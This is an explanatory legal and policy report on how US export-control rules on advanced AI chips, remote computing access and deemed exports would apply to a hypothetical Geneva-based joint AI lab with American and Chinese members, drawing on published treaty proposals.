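# Export-control law in a joint AI lab whose members include the United States and China

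## The proposed lab and the export laws that would reach it

A joint AI lab is one that several governments set up by agreement and own or oversee together, so that advanced AI is developed in one shared place instead of in rival national programmes. So far it exists only in proposals. Export-control law is the set of rules by which a government decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory or pass to foreigners. American companies design most of the chips that train advanced AI, and American law either denies China the best of them or allows their sale only by special permission. A lab with both countries as members would put those chips, time on them, or knowledge about them within reach of the people American law withholds them from.

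Whether such a lab could operate lawfully depends on where its machines are located, who logs in to them, who works beside them, and what the research is for. The published proposals answer only some of these questions.

### Who has proposed a joint lab

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, gives the lab a fixed place in a treaty system that sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the public worldwide. Systems of negligible risk would need no common rules, and those of manageable risk would need a licence under shared standards. States would allow the development and use of systems in the next tier, which the paper calls "tolerable", only inside an international joint lab. Anything riskier would stay banned until safety methods improve.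 Making the lab the single developer is meant to remove the competition that leads companies and countries to cut corners.

The lab would run the only computing facility with permission to train systems above the ceiling for licensed developers. It could use that permission only if a political council, advised by a standards agency, agreed and the likely benefits to the world justified the risk. A core group of states might start the scheme, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply eventually to every country, including the United States and China. This makes export law more important, because a country that joins gives up building such systems at home. If its scientists then cannot enter the lab or use its machines, it has given up the technology and received very little in return. The paper's list of the lab's functions includes computing, authorised development and safety research,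 but not export permissions.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a more detailed plan, with a draft treaty in plain English attached. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but they are still useful because a lawyer can test them.

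The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and 10% goes to all countries "in good standing", meaning roughly those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Later members, including companies, may buy the remaining 23%, though companies get no vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model), need two thirds. The founders together hold 67%, just over that threshold. If China joined later and bought all 23%, it could therefore neither pass nor block a major decision by itself.

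MacAskill calls the scheme "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964, with the United States holding 60.1% of the votes. Members received free access to all inventions and technical data. But these members were allies and friends of the United States, and the Soviet Union launched a separate system in 1971. Although Intelsat is a fair precedent for sharing strategic technology under an American majority, it is a poor one for sharing it with the main rival.

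### The gap in the draft treaty

MacAskill's plan excludes China from the founding members on the presumption that Washington would refuse to include it. China could join later, since the draft treaty invites all other economies and names China among them. MacAskill also leaves Taiwan off the founders' list, partly to make Chinese membership more likely. Every member country would get a share of the profits, some influence over decisions, and the right to buy "frontier chips (e.g. H100s or better)". The H100 is a data-centre processor from the American company Nvidia and a common benchmark for AI computing power.

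Under the proposed treaty, members promise to contribute money or services, to keep their own training runs below a set size unless the project approves, and to abide by the project's other agreements. No clause addresses export law or obliges the United States to grant licences for a member's chips or exempt the project from its regulations. A Chinese member would have a treaty right to buy processors, but the American seller would still need a licence, which the Commerce Department might refuse.

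Chip access is the reward for joining, so the plan depends on somebody being able to deliver it. A plain-English draft can defensibly omit an export exemption, since later negotiators could add one, but the omission matters because licences for China are far from routine. Elsewhere in the same note, Forethought counts it as an advantage for Washington that suppliers would agree to withhold chips from countries not in good standing, with China as a possible example.

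The draft would ease one part of the problem by putting half of the project's computing power on American territory and half on the territory of other founders, so none of the project's own machines would go to China. Export controls would still be a problem for Chinese purchases for use at home, Chinese users connecting remotely and Chinese employees.

### An agreement without a lab

Washington and Beijing could also cooperate by restricting AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which would at first have only those two members and act by consensus. The treaty would ban any training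 run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a total that many models of 2025 had already passed. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> in writing. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds limits on research, including work on more efficient AI chips and training spread over many sites.

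Scher and colleagues disagree with the lab proposals about whether anyone can build such systems safely. They think nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue human aims, and that pooling the work among governments does not supply that knowledge. They accept that a globally monitored development project might come later, as one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

Unlike MacAskill's draft, the one by Scher and colleagues sets rules for chip transfers. Each transfer needs fourteen days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body. Sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, sales to outsiders carry a presumption of denial, and transfers of chip-making equipment need the consent of the whole Executive Council. China, as a party, would benefit from the presumption of approval, but approval by an international body would not count as an American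 export licence. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 statute with which Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for bringing domestic law into line. That statute placed new restrictions on American industry, whereas a joint lab would need Congress or the Commerce Department to relax restrictions.

### An example lab

None of these proposals gives enough detail for a lawyer to say which permissions a lab would need, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Suppose that the United States, China, France and Japan set up a joint laboratory headquartered in Geneva. It has 20,000 American-designed accelerators, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. Chinese institutions may use 10% of the computing time. The staff come from every member country.

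The facts are chosen to bring out the legal problems. Geneva is outside every member country, including the United States, so goods, people and data constantly cross borders. France brings in European Union law, and Japan has its own export controls. Making China a full founder goes further than MacAskill's plan, and Switzerland is not one of the founding countries where MacAskill would allow the machines to be located.

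The lab is large but not enormous. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 20,000 chips of that class would cost some $625 million. Running at half their peak speed, they would take a little over a day to pass the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans training outright, and more than three years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the point at which MacAskill's treaty requires approval. The Chinese share is equivalent to 2,000 accelerators running around the clock.

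### Lists, licences and exceptions

Two sets of American rules matter most. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles, technical data about them and related services. The Treasury runs a separate system of sanctions.

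Each set of rules has its own list of controlled items. The Commerce Control List covers dual-use items, and the US Munitions List covers items "specially designed for military application", according to the staff guide at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. The Commerce entries that matter most for AI hardware are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both entries use performance thresholds, so whether a chip is controlled depends on what it can do, regardless of its brand name or its maker's intentions.

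A licence is an individual permission to send a given item to a given recipient. A licence exception is a standing rule that allows a whole class of exports without a licence, provided the exporter meets the stated conditions. To find out which applies, an exporter has to know what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An end-use control can require a licence because of the intended use alone, even for an item that could otherwise be exported without one.

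An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it, but that does not necessarily mean it needs a licence. An ordinary office laptop taken from California to Geneva and an advanced accelerator sent to a Chinese university are both subject to the EAR. The accelerator needs a licence, while the laptop normally does not.

China is at a disadvantage under both regimes. It belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under an American arms embargo. Under the ITAR, as Berkeley Lab explains, the State Department has a general policy of refusing licences for embargoed countries. If any of the lab's work fell on the Munitions List, licences to share it with the Chinese members would be refused by default.

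### Why American law follows a chip to Geneva

American export control continues to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. According to the April 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world is subject to the EAR. Foreign-made goods can also be subject to the EAR if they contain enough controlled American parts. For most destinations, including China, the usual threshold is 25% of the product's value.

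If the lab buys a server from a warehouse in Texas, the shipment to Geneva is an export. Sending the server on to Paris later would be a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another. Handing it over to a Chinese institute's office in Geneva would be an in-country transfer, because the user would change. The rules apply to each of these steps. Each may need its own permission, and a licence for the export does not automatically cover the other two.

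Many AI chips never pass through Texas or anywhere else in the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. For these the important provision is the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made items under the EAR when American technology or equipment helped to make them. The rule comes in several versions. The one for advanced computing has three parts:

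1. **How the chip came about.** Either the chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or it comes from a factory in which the plant, or some major component of it, is the product of such American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.
2. **What the chip is.** It must fall under 3A090, 4A090 or one of several related entries.
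3. **Where it is going.** The seller must know that it is "destined to any location worldwide".

The third condition, destination, does not exclude any advanced AI chips, because the rule for them applies worldwide. Other versions of the rule apply only to certain destinations; the general national-security version, for example, covers goods bound for three groups of countries. An AI accelerator shipped directly from Taiwan to Geneva is therefore subject to the EAR when it arrives. A chip from a French or Japanese designer would also be covered if it were powerful enough and its factory used American-derived equipment. A parallel provision covers certain model weights produced by training abroad on controlled hardware.

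Licensing depends on the recipient's home country as well as the destination. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence for advanced chips meant for any entity with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement dates from November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note on the guidance, attributes the doubt about the requirement to Washington's retreat from a broader chip rule, and stresses that the requirement applies wherever the entity is physically located. Exporters would therefore still need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese institute that wanted its own machines in Geneva. It is harder to say whether the lab itself might count as partly Chinese, since a body with four governments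 as members has no obvious parent company.

These laws reach far on paper, but how far they reach in practice is open to dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chip controls assume someone can check how buyers use the chips after the sale and detect chips diverted through third countries, but that the controls themselves provide no way to do either. That weakness helps smugglers, but it is of little use to a treaty organisation with a public address, a known inventory and a standing need for spare parts and software updates from American suppliers. Such a lab has to comply with American law, and doing so does not release it from other countries' laws, which BIS says continue to apply alongside the EAR.

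### Four ways to trigger a control

Shipping hardware is the obvious trigger for export controls. After the 20,000 accelerators are delivered, failed processors will need replacing, and within a few years the lab will want to sell or give away the old ones. If the Chinese member asks for its share of the retired machines, granting the request would mean shipping chips to China that may still exceed the control thresholds.

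A researcher in Shanghai can log in to a machine in Geneva, run a job and download the results without any hardware being moved. The EAR defines an export as shipping or transmitting an item, or releasing technology or source code, and renting time on someone else's computer fits that wording badly. Chinese companies could therefore use advanced chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence when they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The lab's promise of 10% of its computing time to Chinese institutions is the kind of arrangement the rule targets.

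Access to a finished model can raise the same difficulty. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department in June 2026 directed the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The case shows that export law can reach a model as well as the chips it runs on, and can do so within days through an order to a single company. It does not show what would happen to a joint lab, because the allied governments had signed no treaty with Washington about these models. A similar order would stop work at the Geneva lab, where most of the staff and three of the four member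 governments would be foreign persons.

If an American engineer explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, or lets the colleague read controlled source code on a screen, the EAR treat this as an export to China if it happens in the United States (a "deemed export") and as a reexport if it happens in Geneva. Published information is exempt, and so are the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. A lab that exists because its systems are too dangerous to build elsewhere would probably keep much of its work secret, and that work would not be exempt.

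Of the activities that can trigger export controls, providing a service is the one an AI researcher is least likely to think of. Berkeley Lab explains that under the ITAR, teaching a foreign national how to design or develop a defence article is an export, whether in the United States or abroad. The EAR likewise restrict what Americans may do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and certain military-intelligence uses. An American safety researcher who spent a week in Geneva helping colleagues test whether a model can assist in weapons design could therefore need a licence, even if they brought nothing with them.

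## Placing the chips and sharing computing time

Before it buys anything, the Geneva lab has to decide where to put its 20,000 accelerators, who will own them and who may use them. The site and owner determine which licences the hardware needs. Promising computing time to Chinese users can add another licence requirement, even if no chip leaves Switzerland.

### Which chips the law covers

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length puts fast, rough arithmetic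 and slower, more precise arithmetic on the same scale. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion and has a TPP of 36,000.

Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as some chips with a lower TPP but high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, so the lab could not avoid these controls by ordering finished servers instead of bare processors. Related entries cover equipment that would otherwise fall under the encryption controls.

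### Choosing the host country

The table shows the legal position in December 2026 for a lab that does not itself count as Chinese. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they start without that expectation.

| Site of the machines | Licence needed to deliver the chips | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
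| United States | None, because delivery is not an export | No application |
| France or Japan | None for the destination; one for the end use if Chinese users get more than a set amount of computing power | Case by case |
| Switzerland | As for France and Japan | Case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | One for the destination, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States; the end-use licence as well | Case by case for the end use; diversion is BIS's stated concern about the destination |
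| China, chips up to the level of the H200 | One for the destination | Case by case if the chips leave from the United States and the seller gives certain assurances; otherwise a presumption of denial |
| China, more powerful chips | One for the destination | Presumption of denial |

An American site is the simplest for hardware. Moving a server from Texas to Virginia is not an export, and bringing a chip from a Taiwanese factory to Virginia is an import. Staffing would be the difficulty, because the deemed-export rules apply to Chinese scientists working on American soil.

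France, Japan and Switzerland are now in a similar position under US export controls on advanced chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that the destination-based licence requirement now applies to three groups of countries of concern (D:1, D:4 and D:5) and to five additional countries. Switzerland is not among them. BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule, so a Taiwanese-made accelerator in Geneva is still subject to the EAR, but its location does not trigger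 a licence requirement.

The five additional countries are those where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will reach unauthorised users. In Singapore, for example, the data-centre company Megaspeed International is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to the NPR report *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need the destination licence in these countries, provided the exporter reports the transaction. A lab with its headquarters in Geneva would not qualify for this exemption, so it would need permission on two grounds, the destination and the Chinese end use. For a Swiss site, it would need permission only for the Chinese end use.

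Switzerland's advantage could disappear. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. A lab plans its buildings over decades, but its host country's status could change while the lab is still being built.

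### Where the owner has its headquarters

A Chinese institute's suppliers need a licence for advanced chips even if the chips are going to Geneva. BIS set out how it reviews these applications in a January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026). BIS may consider an application case by case if the institute wants H200s for its campus in Shanghai, but it applies a presumption of denial if the same chips are for the institute's office in Geneva. This is odd, because American inspectors could visit Geneva far more easily, but it makes sense as a defence against Chinese companies that build computing capacity in third countries out of sight. For a joint lab, it means that the Chinese member should not own machines in Geneva under its own name.

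The lab itself would own the chips. Because it has its headquarters in Switzerland and no parent company, it falls outside the headquarters test on an ordinary reading. That reading would become harder to defend if the founders moved the headquarters to Beijing or registered the machines to a Chinese state company. Suppliers will ask about ownership, since BIS now requires chip exporters and data centres to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by Chinese persons. It would be worth asking BIS for a written opinion before ordering, because if BIS decided that the lab was a Chinese-headquartered entity, the presumption of denial would apply to all 20,000 accelerators.

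### The policy on H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, placing the machines in China was unrealistic because BIS presumed that it would refuse a license. Under the new policy, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, so both chips qualify for this review. The B200 exceeds both limits.

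To obtain this treatment, the exporter has to give BIS a long certificate, part of which protects American buyers. Sales to China must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers, and the total TPP of a chip model sent to China may not exceed half of the total shipped to users in the United States. Samples from every shipment must also be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory. This testing requirement sends Taiwanese-made chips through the United States on their way to China, which lets Washington collect a 25% tariff, as Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

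Other conditions would matter more to a lab. The exporter must describe the site's physical security and how the operator screens its customers, and must confirm that no military or weapons user will have access. The licence application must name every intended remote user from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An operator that rents out computing time needs BIS's consent to pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the application. A joint lab exists to share its models among its members. If it were in China, it would need BIS's consent, in the original licence or later, for each new recipient of the weights, and France and Japan might reasonably object to an American agency having that power over a jointly owned model.

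In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that sellers had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, enough for more than forty labs the size of the Geneva one. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that these figures cover six months. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, so BIS does not automatically reject buyers on that list.

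In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also has its own approval process for imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with American policy, which offers case-by-case review only for users located in China or Macau. Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments.

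Sales then picked up. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, but told analysts on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. A lab that put its machines in China would thus need BIS and Beijing to allow the sale, as well as a willing seller, which it could not count on in late 2026.

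The January rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, which also limits what the Geneva lab could do with its old machines. A shipment from Switzerland to China is a reexport, so the presumption of denial applies even to an ageing H100. China therefore could not expect to take home its share of the retired hardware. The lab might send the machines back to the United States and apply to export them from there, although BIS plainly wrote the certificate for new chips.

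### Using Chinese chips instead

With China among its founders, the lab could ask Huawei for Ascend accelerators, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. But American law also applies to these chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, finance, transport, store, use or otherwise deal in an item while knowing that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it, or is about to.

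In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on how this prohibition applies to advanced Chinese chips. It reasoned that any Chinese chip powerful enough for entry 3A090 was probably designed with American software, made with American equipment, or both. The designer and the factory would then have needed American licences, which they probably did not have. BIS applies this presumption to three Huawei chips by name, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The presumed violation lies in how Huawei made the chip, so sending the chip to Switzerland does not cure it, even though an equivalent Nvidia chip could go there without a destination licence.

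The guidance warns that using Ascend chips risks violating American export controls, but it does not ban their use outright. BIS at first announced that using them anywhere in the world was a violation, then dropped that wording. A buyer can rebut the presumption by confirming with the supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the delivery of the finished chip. BIS also said it would not pursue anyone who acquires the chips only to test what they can do. A lab could therefore take a few apart, but training a model on thousands of them would expose the lab, its staff and its American suppliers to penalties. As a founder, the United States could authorise the use, and the lab would need that authorisation in writing. The guidance predates both 2026 chip rules, so lawyers would want BIS to confirm that it still interprets the prohibition the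 same way.

Even with permission, Chinese hardware would be second best. Tang and Tran report that the H200 is generally better than the Ascend series in software, large-cluster networking and performance per watt, though the gap narrows when engineers tune a system closely to Ascend chips. They also cite an estimate that the January policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. A lab that asked for 20,000 Ascends would compete with Chinese companies for a scarce product.

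The lab would still face export controls if it designed its own accelerator. Chip factories must presume that an advanced processor falls under the strictest part of 3A090 unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This restriction would apply to a design team in Shanghai even if the finished chips were for Geneva.

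### From cloud computing as a free service to a licensed use

Chinese companies were free to rent time on chips abroad because of BIS's opinions. In an advisory opinion of January 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not consider it an export when a company let a foreigner use software hosted on an American server, as long as the foreigner could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Under those opinions, the Geneva lab could have given its Chinese members any amount of computing time.

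The November rule works around the opinions without overturning them. In a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, BIS attached a condition to the delivery of the chips, but it did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. Wiley accordingly describes the older position as materially narrower but not entirely gone. The legal status of arrangements made before November is less certain. Morrison Foerster says BIS made several contestable assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users.

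### How the remote-access rule works

The rule covers chips under 3A090 (except separately sold high-bandwidth memory), computers under 4A090, and the related encryption entries, software and technology. It applies to any export, reexport or in-country transfer of these items, including delivery to Geneva.

The seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that a data centre will use the items to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer knowledge from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An ordinary cloud company may be able to say it did not know who was behind a customer, but the lab's suppliers could not claim ignorance, because its founders would have promised China 10% of the computing time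 in a public agreement.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, which takes at least 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The Chinese share of the Geneva lab is 2,000 chips, well over the threshold with either chip.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Number of chips that exceeds the threshold | 758 | 334 |
| TPP of the Chinese share (2,000 chips) | 31,664,000 | 72,000,000 |
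| Chinese share as a multiple of the threshold | 2.6 | 6 |
| Largest share of a 20,000-chip lab that stays below the threshold | 3.8% | 1.7% |

Because the threshold is fixed, the permitted share shrinks each time the lab replaces its chips with faster ones. A Chinese share of 3% would need no end-use licence in a lab full of H100s, but would need one if the lab replaced them with the same number of B200s.

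TPP measures speed, but the lab has promised a share of computing time. The Chinese institutions could receive 2,000 accelerators all year or the whole machine for about five weeks. Either arrangement would provide the same number of operations over the year, but the second would give them access to more than 316 million TPP during those five weeks, about 26 times the threshold. It is safer to assume that BIS will consider the highest TPP that Chinese users can access at once. If it does, the lab's founding agreement should state how many chips a member may use at once, as well as its share of the total computing time.

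The lab cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading its machines over several buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. If Chinese users had 500 H100s in Geneva and 500 in a linked data center in Lyon, each site would supply about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but their combined 15.8 million would exceed it.

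Unconnected sites are a weak point in the rule. Months before BIS issued it, experts whom Tang and Tran consulted observed that someone could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, so a regulator might have to set its threshold at a tenth of the size it wanted to regulate. This gap helps a company that hides its computing by using several rental accounts more than it helps a lab that wants to train one large model on one large machine.

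The rule also applies if a lab starts without China and later changes who uses its chips. When a data centre begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence, even if that party took no part in the original purchase. Under MacAskill's plan, China may join after the other founders have built the project. If the project then opened its machines to Chinese institutions on a large scale, the operator would need American permission for chips that it had owned for years and had not moved.

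The lab also cannot rely on foreign assembly to avoid the controls, because BIS has removed the EAR's usual *de minimis* relief for foreign products with little American content. If a French manufacturer builds American accelerators into a supercomputer, the remote-access rule still applies to those chips.

The rule has one exception based on type of work, for commercial recommender systems such as the software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. The exception would not help the lab, because training advanced AI models is the activity the rule is meant to control.

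Once the lab's supplier applies, BIS reviews the application case by case. This is a better starting point than the presumption of denial that a Chinese institute would face if it bought its own machines for Geneva, and it lets a joint lab argue for approval by citing features such as common oversight and a known list of users. But approval is not guaranteed, and BIS had barely begun to apply the rule by December 2026.

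Data centres that supplied Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". A new lab has no existing service, so it would need its licence from the start. The grace period would affect the lab only if it rented space from an operator that already had large Chinese customers, because restrictions imposed over those customers could cut off the operator's supply of chips. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster says industry should comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

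### Whether universities and ministries count

The lab's Chinese users would be research institutes, universities and perhaps a ministry. BIS's summary of its rule refers to "companies" with headquarters in China, but the explanation that follows refers to computing power "to or for an entity" with headquarters there. A university in Beijing is clearly an entity, though few people would call it a company.

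It is probably safer to read the November rule as covering entities in general, not just companies. In the January rule on H200s, BIS used the phrase "company or other entity" when it barred laboratories under Chinese control from testing chips, which suggests that it regards companies as one kind of entity among several. The wider reading also fits the purpose of the November rule, which is to keep Chinese military and intelligence bodies from using American chips to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks. Exempting ministries and state universities would leave out some of the users who worry BIS most. However, BIS repeatedly chose the word "companies", and exporters are entitled to rely on a regulation's wording. It would still be rash to build a 20,000-chip laboratory relying on that argument without a written answer from BIS.

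Routing the computing time through an international organisation does not solve the problem, even if the lab has no Chinese parent. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", and a lab that passes computing time on to Chinese institutes gives them indirect access. The lab can argue that work by its own staff for its own purposes is not a service to China, even if some of those staff are Chinese citizens, because this rule depends on where an entity has its headquarters, not on a person's nationality. Scientists on secondment from a university in Beijing who send their results home would be a harder case, because the lab would arguably be supplying computing power "for" the university.

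It is also unclear whether BIS counts all the Chinese users together. Ten institutes with 200 H100s each would have about 3.2 million TPP apiece, well below 12 million if the limit applies to each entity separately. If it applies to all of them jointly, their total of about 32 million would far exceed it. The word "aggregate" and the plural "companies" suggest the joint reading, which also fits BIS's aim better, since otherwise a large Chinese group could avoid the limit by dividing its work among subsidiaries.

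### Whether the rule reaches machines inside the United States

BIS's own descriptions of the rule also differ on where the data centres must be. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to data centres "in third countries". (The title uses the administration's official name for AI.) The summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", but the explanation refers to data centres "wherever located", which on its face includes those in Virginia.

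The way the rule works favours the narrower reading. A licence is required only when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item within a foreign country, and delivering a chip to Virginia is none of these. The rule would therefore not apply, and the older view that remote computing is not an export would still govern. Tang and Tran had anticipated this difference in February 2026. The experts they consulted thought limits on overseas data centres "quite doable", because the US government can make them a condition of the export, but found American sites legally more complex. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to bring some remote access under export law, which would hardly have been necessary if the authority had been clear.

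Under the present rules, the lab could probably put its machines in the United States and let Chinese institutions use 2,000 of them from Shanghai without a licence under § 744.24. What those users could lawfully download is a separate question, although the November rule also removed the control-list entry for model weights. MacAskill's plan, however, would put half of the project's computing power in America and half in other founding countries. If the two halves worked as one system, BIS could read "wherever located" to mean that the American machines count towards the threshold for the foreign ones. A supplier shipping accelerators to the foreign half would then need a licence even if most of the Chinese computing time came from the American half.

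## Giving staff access to code, model weights and know-how

The lab's staff will read manuals, write code and explain their work to one another. American law can treat any of these acts as an export, even when nothing leaves the room. As of December 2026, this is less restrictive for a lab with Chinese employees than it sounds, because most AI research knowledge is not on the control list and the main licence requirement for advanced-chip technology does not apply to staff.

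### What counts as a release

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. "Technology" means information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as a circuit layout or a repair manual. Source code is a program in the form that people write and read, and object code is the compiled form that a machine runs.

Under BIS's definition, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Showing a foreign visitor design drawings on a screen is a release even if the visitor keeps no copy, and so is describing the drawings over lunch. Letting the visitor walk past a rack of servers is not a release, because it reveals nothing the law protects. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide for staff at a US national laboratory in California, also counts hands-on training that involves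 "use" technology for controlled equipment.

Anyone who shares a password or decryption key, knowing that an unauthorised release of technology will result, needs the same permission as they would to release the technology itself. Sending or storing an unclassified file is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party has the key and nobody deliberately stores it in a D:5 country. The lab could therefore keep American code in an encrypted archive in Geneva and let Chinese administrators maintain the disks, but it could not rely on this rule for a backup in Shanghai, because China is a D:5 country.

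### Whose nationality counts

Inside the United States, a release to a foreign person is an export to the country where that person most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency. Abroad, BIS applies the same test to anyone from a country other than the one where the release takes place. In Geneva, explaining controlled technology to a French or Chinese colleague is therefore a deemed reexport to France or China. Explaining it to a Swiss colleague is not a deemed reexport, because the release takes place in Switzerland.

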